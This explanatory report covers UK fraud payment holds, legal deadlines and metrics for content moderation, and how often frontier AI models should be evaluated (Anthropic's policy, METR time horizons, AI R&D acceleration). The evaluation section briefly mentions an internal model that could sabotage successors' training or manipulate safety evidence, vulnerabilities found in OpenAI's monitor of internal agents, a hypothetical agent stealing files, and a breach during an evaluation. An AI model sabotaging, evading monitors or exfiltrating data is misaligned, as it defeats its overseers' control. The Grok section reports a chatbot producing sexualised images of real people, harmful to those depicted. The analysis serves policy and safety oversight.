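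Supporters argue that victims need time away from the scammer's pressure. EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes the minister who announced the plan in March 2024 as saying it would help banks and police to "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent". US experience suggests that contacting victims can help. In 2025 the FBI notified 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78 percent of them hadn't known they were being deceived. The FBI estimates its warnings saved them $226 million.

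Recovering money afterwards is less reliable. In 2025 the FBI tried to have payments frozen in 3,900 cases and succeeded for 58 percent of the money, or $679 million. That amount was only about 3 percent of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

Software that sends 5,000 payments in an hour can't make a held payment arrive sooner, but the bank still needs enough staff to investigate. If each payment requires a 20-minute call, 40 people working eight hours a day would need more than five days to make the calls, and the hold would expire before they finished.

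The main argument against holds is that they delay honest payments. Suppose a bank handles one million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. If it holds 70 of the fraudulent payments and only one in every 1,000 honest ones, it still delays about 14 honest payments for each fraudulent one. Firms told the FCA that a shop might assume a delayed payment had failed and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. Under these rules, a customer who misses an investment opportunity because of a hold gets no compensation.

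The victim may also still believe the scammer when the hold ends. Some firms warned the FCA that a customer who trusts the scammer could pay through another bank if theirs refused. The FCA therefore clarified that banks can use the delay to try to talk the customer out of paying. Four business days may be too short for this if the scammer has spent months gaining the customer's trust. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments, according to UK Finance, so a bank that misses the first few may still be able to intervene, though the victim will already have lost money.

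Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that stronger controls against APP fraud appear to have made some payments slower or more difficult, but it found limited evidence of serious wider harm to customers or businesses. These findings cover the controls as a whole, not holds alone. The benefits of holds are also hard to isolate because the new rules took effect only about three weeks after banks had to start reimbursing victims up to £85,000. That requirement, which Reuters reporter Seers says no other country has, gives British banks a strong financial reason to stop scams by any means available.

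Some firms asked the FCA to make banks report how many payments they delay in each channel, such as online banking or third-party apps. To judge whether the delays are worthwhile, the regulator would also need to know how many delayed payments were legitimate and how many victims cancelled their payment without sending the money some other way.

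## Content moderation deadlines: when the clock starts and how fast content spreads

Social media platforms usually publish posts first and remove harmful ones later, whereas a bank can hold a suspicious payment before delivering it. Many platforms work to a service-level agreement, a promise to respond within a stated time. Several governments now set legal deadlines for responding to harmful posts, and platforms that miss them can face penalties or lose legal protection.

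### What starts the legal clock

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which covers terrorist content, is the strictest of these laws. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated fakes. India shortened its deadlines in February 2026, according to an official statement reported in PTI's *Govt slashes online content takedown time to 2 hours for sensitive matters* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers all illegal content and requires platforms to publish how long they take to act on it, but sets no general deadline in hours.

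| Law | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist-content regulation | The platform receives a removal order from a national authority | 1 hour |
| US Take It Down Act | The platform receives a valid request from the person shown or their representative | 48 hours |
| India, unlawful content | The platform receives a court order or a reasoned notice from the government | 3 hours (previously 36) |
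| India, sensitive complaints such as nudity or impersonation | The platform receives the complaint | 2 hours (previously 24) |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform receives a notice or an official order | No fixed number of hours |

All of these clocks start after the post goes up. The EU's one-hour rule is based on the idea that terrorist content does most of its harm in the first hours after it appears, according to the legal journal eucrim. But before the hour begins, an official has to find the post, decide that it is terrorist content and write an order giving the reasons and the exact web address. If this takes two days, a platform that removes the post 59 minutes after receiving the order still meets the deadline.

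The hour can also start later. If the order contains an obvious error, the hour starts when the authority corrects the error. If a technical failure outside the platform's control prevents removal, the hour starts when the failure ends. Each order carries a time stamp and the platform reports when it removed the content, so authorities can check compliance to the minute.

In the United States, the 48-hour clock starts with a valid request, so the person in the image usually has to discover the fake first. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the 48-hour rule on May 19, 2026, according to Techopedia (2026).

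The Digital Services Act sets no deadline, but it produces more useful data. Platforms must publish the median time they take to act on notices and official orders. All but the smallest must also send an explanation of each removal to a public database, with the dates of the post and the restriction. Truong and colleagues used this database to estimate how long illegal content stayed online. But the database records only the day, so a post that was up for one hour can look the same as one that was up for 20.

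### What a shorter deadline achieves

Imagine a post whose views arrive at a steadily halving rate, and a clock that starts at posting. The half-life formula gives these results:

| Half-life of views | Time from posting to removal | Share of views before removal |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 24 hours | 94% |
| 6 hours | 1 hour | 11% |

If posts spread four times faster, a 24-hour deadline that used to prevent half of the views would prevent only about 6 percent. A one-hour deadline would still prevent 89 percent, but only if somebody reported the post immediately.

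India's new deadline for removing content, three hours instead of 36, may prevent few views if the removal order arrives late. Business Standard (2026) reports that the government shortened its deadlines after hearing that the old ones were too long to stop content from going viral. If a post's views have a half-life of six hours and the order arrives as soon as the post goes up, removal after 36 hours comes after 98 percent of the views, and removal after three hours comes after 29 percent. If the order arrives a day after posting, the figures are 99.9 and 96 percent, so the shorter deadline prevents only about 4 percent of the views.

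A government that wants to reduce views therefore also has to measure how long its own officials take to send an order. Better software might help them find posts sooner, or it might lead them to send more orders for old posts by making these easier to find. In the second case, platforms could meet every deadline while the average order prevented fewer views.

### Three indicators and what they miss

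Platforms often report their **median time to action**, the time it took them to deal with half of the cases they closed. This leaves out how long a post was up before someone reported it, and it doesn't show how slow the slowest cases were. If a platform closes 60 percent of its cases within two hours, the median is under two hours whether the others take a day or a year. A post with a million views also counts the same as one with ten. Auditors can check the stated times by submitting test reports, but this doesn't show how many people saw the real posts.

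Another common indicator is the **share of removed posts that were taken down before any user reported them**. If a platform's software finds 95 harmful posts and users report another five, the share is 95 percent. Harmful posts that nobody has found aren't counted, so the share stays at 95 percent even if 900 of them are still online. If users lose faith in the reporting button and report only one post instead of five, the share rises to 99 percent. A post can also get a million views before the software removes it and still count as removed before any report.

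**Prevalence** is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. Platforms estimate it by having reviewers judge the content in a random sample of views. Meta publishes such estimates, and YouTube has a similar measure called the violative view rate. Prevalence comes closest to measuring harm because it includes posts that nobody reported and gives more weight to posts that more people saw.

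Prevalence, the share of views that go to harmful posts, can fall without any reduction in harm. If 10 million of a platform's 10 billion monthly views go to harmful posts, prevalence is 0.1 percent. If harmless AI-generated videos then add another 10 billion monthly views, prevalence halves to 0.05 percent, although people see as many harmful posts as before. Publishing the estimated number of harmful views alongside prevalence would let readers see that this number had not fallen.

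Rare harms are also difficult to measure this way. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, a sample of 10,000 views contains about 10 harmful ones, but could easily contain 5 or 15 by chance. A fake nude image seen by 300 classmates can devastate a teenager but has almost no effect on a large platform's prevalence figure.

### Copies and variants

All three indicators become harder to interpret when the same material returns in many versions. Suppose a video would attract 100,000 views with a half-life of six hours, and the platform removes it after one hour, at about 11,000 views. A program then uploads a slightly altered version, the platform removes that after an hour too, and this continues for a day. If each version finds a new audience of the same size, the 24 versions collect about 260,000 views, compared with 100,000 if the platform had left the original up.

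The median time to action is still one hour because the platform counts each version as a new case. If it grouped the versions and started the clock at the first upload, it would find that the video had been online in some version for 24 hours. Prevalence would include the extra views but might not show that they all came from one video.

Laws mostly deal with exact copies. An EU order names a specific web address, and the Take It Down Act requires "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. Computers can recognize an identical file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Altering a single pixel changes an ordinary hash completely. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes such as compression or resizing, but an AI tool can make an entirely new fake of the same person that neither kind of hash will match.

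India now requires large platforms to search automatically for exact copies. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies rather than to more legal requests, so the figures don't show that unlawful content became 130 times more common. They also don't show whether people saw less of it, because each restricted copy counts the same regardless of how many people would have viewed it.

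### Why a late removal can still help

In Schneider and Rizoiu's model of Twitter posts, removal after 24 hours still prevented 29 percent of the harm for one hashtag and 13 percent for another. This is the main counterargument to the half-life calculation, which suggests that a 24-hour deadline is almost useless on a fast platform.

The model is a self-exciting point process, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each post makes further posts more likely, and those can lead to others in turn. A post's effect fades with time. The two main quantities are the average number of posts that each post directly causes and the time in which half of these appear.

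If each post directly causes an average of 0.5 others, one post eventually leads to one more (0.5 in the first generation, 0.25 in the second, and so on). If each causes 0.9 others, one post eventually leads to nine more. These nine arrive over more generations, so a larger share of them is still to come after a day. Late removal can therefore prevent a larger share of the harm from the posts that spread most.

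Schneider and Rizoiu concluded that moderators can reduce harm even on fast platforms if they focus on the posts likely to prompt the most further posts. A team with more reports than it can handle could use this to decide which to read first. The 24-hour delay matches a voluntary European code on hate speech, in which companies agreed to review most valid notices within a day.

Even in this model, most of the harm comes before removal. Two political hashtags on one platform can't represent all harmful content, and many posts that used them were probably legal. The model measures harm by the number of further posts, although a single post can reach one person or a million. It also assumes that people don't upload removed material again, whereas the program in the video example does. AI could change both of the model's main quantities, so estimates based on how people have shared posts might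 not apply to automated accounts.

### When reports arrive faster than reviewers can read them

A team that can review 1,000 reports a day but receives 1,200 falls 200 further behind every day. After 30 days it has 6,000 unread reports, and the backlog keeps growing until the team gets faster or fewer reports arrive.

If reviewers take the oldest report first, the problem is easy to see, because after ten days the backlog is 2,000 reports, or two days' work, and new reports start to miss a 48-hour deadline. But if reviewers take the newest or easiest reports first, they might close 1,000 a day within two hours and never reach the others. After a month, the median response time for closed reports is still under two hours, while some people have waited 30 days without an answer.

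Including open reports in the median closing time doesn't reveal the backlog. The team has closed 30,000 of 36,000 reports, or 83 percent, so the median is still under two hours. A manager would notice the backlog by checking the age of the oldest unread report, or how long it takes to close 90 percent of all reports, because the team hasn't closed that many.

Delays can grow sharply even before a team runs out of capacity, because reports arrive irregularly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the calculation is:

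average time to a decision = average review time ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

If a review takes five minutes on average and the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time, the average report takes 50 minutes from arrival to decision. If 10 percent more reports arrive, the reviewer is busy 99 percent of the time and the average rises to 500 minutes, more than eight hours. A large team copes better with irregular arrivals, but its delays also rise steeply as it approaches full capacity.

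AI could increase the number of harmful posts, and people could also use it to write more reports. Governments already send platforms many requests. In *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, Sinha (2026) reports that Indian agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026. That is almost 2,000 a day across all platforms, each with a three-hour deadline, though Sinha doesn't attribute the number to AI.

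A platform that can't review every report in time can still meet the deadline by removing posts without reviewing them properly. The Take It Down Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore advises platforms to err on the side of removal unless the content is clearly lawful. A platform that automatically removed everything users reported would have a very short median time to action, but anyone could use its reporting system to silence other people.

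### Sexualised images made with Grok

In the last days of 2025, many users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photos of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, often as a reply to the original photo. Making an image took no skill and only a few seconds, so the number of images grew much faster than it could have if people had edited the photos by hand.

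The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, partly with AI, and scaled up the results. About 65 percent of the sample was sexualised. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

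The New York Times separately estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The two estimates use different periods and definitions, but both imply hundreds of thousands of sexualised images a day. Neither shows how many people saw them. The Center didn't examine users' prompts, so its total may include images of invented people and images of real people who had consented.

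Grok produced 3 million images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. At that rate, it would have produced almost 550,000 more in the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act allows for removing one image. If each took 30 seconds to review, keeping up would have required 95 reviewers working at all hours. The removal rule did not yet apply in January 2026, but even with perfect compliance, victims would have had to find and report every new image of themselves.

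X could reduce the number of images more effectively by changing Grok. On January 9 it allowed only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's replies, and the following week it announced that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked access to Grok.

Regulators examined risk assessment as well as removal times. On January 12, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks to its users and removed illegal content swiftly. On January 26, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them. Both investigations began after the 11 days the Center studied. When a tool can produce 190 images a minute, assessing the risks before release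 is more likely to prevent harm than a deadline that starts with a complaint.

### AI also speeds up moderation

Platforms can use AI to find harmful posts before anyone reports them, which removes the wait for a report that legal deadlines don't count. They can also use it to apply new rules faster. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could cut the time needed to write and refine a moderation policy from months to hours. The model labelled posts about as well as human moderators with light training, but worse than experienced ones. OpenAI sells such models, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

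Filtering posts before publication can prevent more views of harmful content than a shorter removal deadline. Suppose harmful posts have a half-life of six hours. A platform that removes them all an hour after posting allows 11 percent of the views they would otherwise get. If a second platform blocks 90 percent before publication and removes the rest after 24 hours, it allows about 9 percent, assuming the blocked posts would have been as popular as the others. But the second platform's median time to action for the posts that get through is 24 times as long, so a regulator that compared only this number would prefer the first platform, even though it allows more views.

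However, the filter can block more harmless posts than harmful ones. If 1,000 of every million posts are harmful, and the filter catches 90 percent of them but also blocks 1 percent of the rest, it blocks 900 harmful posts and almost 10,000 harmless ones. None of the three indicators includes wrongly blocked posts. A platform can estimate how many there are by having people review a random sample of blocked posts.

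A case in India suggests that even a search for exact copies can go wrong. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party sued Meta and the government in November 2026, after Meta restricted posts including a birthday greeting and a wedding invitation. According to the lawsuit, the posts had only the name or photograph of party leader Rahul Gandhi in common. The software may have matched a photo from a restricted post regardless of the new text around it, but the cause is not publicly known. Vengattil and Kalra report that Meta told the party it was neutral and was following Indian law. The court has adjourned the case until January 18.

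Sinha writes that Meta blocked some of the party's posts on the day they appeared but took months to block others, and later restored some of the blocked posts. Matching exact copies is an old technique that doesn't require modern AI, so the Indian figures show what automation can do at scale but provide little evidence about newer models.

A wrongly removed post loses its audience as quickly as a harmful one. When an EU country orders a platform based in another member state to remove a post, the user has 48 hours to ask the authority in the platform's country to check the order, and the authority then has 72 hours to decide. If both take the full time, a lawful post with a half-life of six hours comes back after 120 hours, or 20 half-lives, when almost nobody would still have been looking for it.

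## AI model evaluations: how often to test when progress speeds up

After Grok generated sexualised images, regulators asked whether X had assessed the risks in advance. Companies that build the most advanced AI models assess risks partly through evaluations, which test what a model can do. An evaluation might check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer system or do the work of an AI researcher. But the result describes the model on the day of the test, and developers then keep training it, give it new tools and use it to build a successor.

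Developers schedule regular evaluations so that a model doesn't gain a dangerous ability between two tests, while everyone still relies on the earlier result. Suppose a developer plans to add stronger safeguards once its model can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. In the latest test, the model's limit was four hours, and the next test is six months away. If the limit doubles every seven months, it will be 7.2 hours by then, so the developer can wait for the next test. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the model will pass ten hours in less than five months, and the developer will rely on an outdated result for more than a month.

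### How Anthropic changed its interval

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. This is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, and its versions show how one company's cadence has changed:

| Version | Change that triggers a test or report | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | 3 months |
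| 2024 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | 6 months |
| 2026 | Updates between reports on the risks of individual models | Risk report every 3 to 6 months |

Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from half as many chips, a developer using the same number of chips as before doubles its effective compute. Under this trigger, tests are due after a set increase in effective compute, however long that increase takes. The time limit was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which can add abilities to a finished model with little extra computing.

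Anthropic extended the time limit to six months in 2024 after finishing a round of tests three days late. It had used the extra days to improve its elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best it can do. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company argued that the longer limit would avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

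Testing less often can be reasonable if it allows more careful tests, because a rushed test can miss an ability the model already has. Whether the longer interval is better depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a rushed test understates a model's ability by a factor of 1.5, while a careful test measures it correctly. If ability doubles every seven months, a developer that runs rushed tests every three months underestimates its model by a factor of 2.0 just before the next test. Careful tests every six months reduce that to 1.8, so the longer interval is better. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, the factors are 2.7 and 3.2, and the rushed tests are better.

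Under the 2023 policy, tests were also supposed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold rise in effective compute away from danger. This safety buffer left some room beyond the fourfold rise between tests. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

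In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) around risk reports, which cover its models' abilities, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. The policy explains the change as a response to competition. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its own models' risk acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a reason to limit unilateral commitments, but it doesn't explain why three to six months is the right interval between reports.

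A report published on schedule can also be weak. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 report said about AI that automates AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was its reliance on a survey of how staff used the model, which had too few participants and overly coarse questions. Someone who checked only whether Anthropic published its reports on schedule would have missed this.

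### Rules at other companies and in law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began by using numbers to decide when to test, and later moved towards events and judgement. Under its first *Preparedness Framework* (2023), OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) instead describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

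Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for a test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The 2025 versions have no fixed interval. The company sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level, so that tests should catch a model before it reaches that level, and it may test more often if progress makes the gap too small. The developer in the hacking example tests every six months and worries about ten-hour tasks. Its alert threshold would have to be 5.5 hours if ability doubles every seven months, and about 3.1 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months.

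Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to update their safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

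Both sets of rules have deadlines for reporting incidents:

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
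| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

These deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. If an AI agent steals confidential files on March 1 and staff discover this on June 1, a report on June 15, three and a half months after the theft, is still on time. How soon staff find out depends on how well they monitor their own systems, so a developer with poor monitoring could report few incidents and meet every deadline. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI has said that it patched those affecting systems in use.

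### The length of task a model can complete

To decide how often to test, a developer needs to know how fast models are improving. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes 50 percent of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

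A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and sometimes completed the rest.

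Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The leading models in March 2025 could manage one-hour tasks, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The change was gradual, as METR's chart already showed a doubling about every four months before the November update (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

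The growth formula from the hotel's water tank shows how much the horizon changes between tests:

| Interval between tests | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

A three-month testing interval now allows about as much growth as a six-month interval did at the older pace. To keep growth between tests to 1.35-fold, as a three-month interval once did, a developer would now have to test about every 47 days. METR typically takes one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and adding two weeks of evaluation time to a three-month interval raises the growth from 1.8-fold to almost twofold.

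### Why a doubled horizon is not a doubled risk

Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 40 hours, and a model's chance of completing it equals the model's horizon in hours divided by the horizon plus 40. Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 hours then raises the chance from 20 to 33 percent, and doubling it from 160 to 320 hours raises the chance from 80 to 89 percent. The chance less than doubles in both cases, and it rises by fewer percentage points in the second.

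Equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally difficult for the models either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Among tasks that took people about two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI.

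Harm also depends on factors the time horizon doesn't measure, such as whether safeguards block the request, how many people try, and whether the plan requires physical skill. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave novices no significant advantage in completing the core biology tasks. But a small improvement can matter a great deal if many people try. If 10,000 people attempt an attack and their chance of success rises from 1 to 2 percent, about 100 more attacks would succeed. The time horizon can help developers estimate how quickly a test result goes out of date, but they need other evidence to judge the danger.

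### How good is the ruler?

A time horizon is only as accurate as the estimates of how long its tasks take people. For some tasks METR has only a few successful human attempts, and for others it relies on experts' guesses. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in these times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60 percent.

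In November the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

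The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves because an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out. If every horizon is really half as long as METR estimates, a rise from 10 hours to 20 is really a rise from 5 to 10, which is still one doubling. A developer can therefore have more confidence in a test interval based on the doubling time than in a rule that requires new safeguards at exactly 20 hours. If the 3.6-month estimate is off by 10 percent, the horizon grows between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold in six months. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish sooner and make long tasks look shorter than they are. This error might not cancel out, so it could change the doubling time.

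The time horizon of an individual model is much harder to estimate. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, its best estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and the model had nearly exhausted them. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which corresponds to about 13 months of progress at a 3.6-month doubling time. A single test could easily miss the growth a developer is trying to detect over three months.

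### Checkable tasks and real work

A more basic objection is that a computer can check the answers to METR's main tasks. Developers can use the same kind of checking to train models, by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several measures of AI ability had clearly accelerated since 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

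METR tried some tasks of this kind in its November update. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and the staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. It uses a stricter horizon, the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that the models could handle real tasks of only about 9 to 12 minutes this reliably.

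Naam estimated these horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability. METR didn't measure them directly, and the scores might not convert well into task lengths. The choice of 80 percent also matters. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours, about a tenth of METR's 27. Some tasks in a company's records may also be impossible for anyone, and if more than one in five are, no model could reach 80 percent.

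The size of the gap between METR's tasks and real work matters less for the test interval than whether the gap is growing. If AI's time horizon on real work were always shorter than on METR's tasks by the same factor, both horizons would have the same doubling time. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR-based estimates predicted. If that continues, test results about messy work will stay valid longer than a 3.6-month doubling time suggests.

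Which pace to use depends on the danger. A model that tries to break into a computer can see immediately whether it succeeded, so hacking resembles METR's tasks. A long fraud that depends on winning people's trust is more like the messy work in Naam's comparison. A developer might therefore need to test for hacking more often than for fraud. Even within research, results vary widely. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs its models.

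### METR's investigation at Anthropic

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, which could make AI progress accelerate. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

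The main measure was a combined score on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

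METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. People still did the most important work because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training by itself.

The result depends on how the analyst handles the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

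dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the public graph and found that one large jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, also fitted the data well. The distinction matters for a test schedule. After a single jump, a developer needs one extra test, but if progress has permanently become faster, it needs a shorter interval.

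Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

Much of the evidence is still secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models. One member of the team also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict checked that person's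 work. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible, while Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

### A threshold reported as "not yet"

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, if AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. A doubled rate means the company's models improve as much in one year as they normally would in two.

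In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

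METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of its current models.

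A yes-or-no status doesn't show how close a company is to its threshold. With an estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2, a small change in method could reverse the status. If Anthropic had published the estimate and its uncertainty in August, readers could have prepared for the November announcement.

METR's outside review also took time. It was published 113 days after July 15, long enough for the time horizon to double at the current pace. The review was still useful because it corrected the public account of how fast AI was speeding up research. But a reader who learned in November that the July models were low-risk needed separate evidence about the models Anthropic was using by then.

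### What more frequent tests can miss

Suppose a company finishes a model in January, lets its researchers use it for ten weeks, and tests it just before release in March. Its records show that it tested every model before release, but its researchers had been relying on this one untested. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Anthropic warns in its policy that a model used this widely inside an AI company could sabotage the training of its successors or manipulate the evidence about their safety.

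Serious incidents can happen during testing. dprkay links to an OpenAI report on a July 19 breach of the company's own infrastructure during an evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI's review before staff use and California's reports on internal risks address the period before release, but a developer also has to secure its test environment.

Tests triggered by computing power can miss a different kind of change. Anthropic's policy gives an example of ordinary progress in which, each year, a developer uses three times as much computing power and better algorithms make each unit three times as productive, so effective compute rises ninefold. At double that rate of progress, it rises 81-fold a year.

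Suppose AI progress doubles in speed because algorithms improve faster, while computing power still triples each year. A developer that tests after every fourfold rise in raw computing power will still test every 15 months, but effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, will rise 256-fold between tests rather than 16-fold. If the developer instead tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, the interval will shrink from 7.6 months to 3.8.

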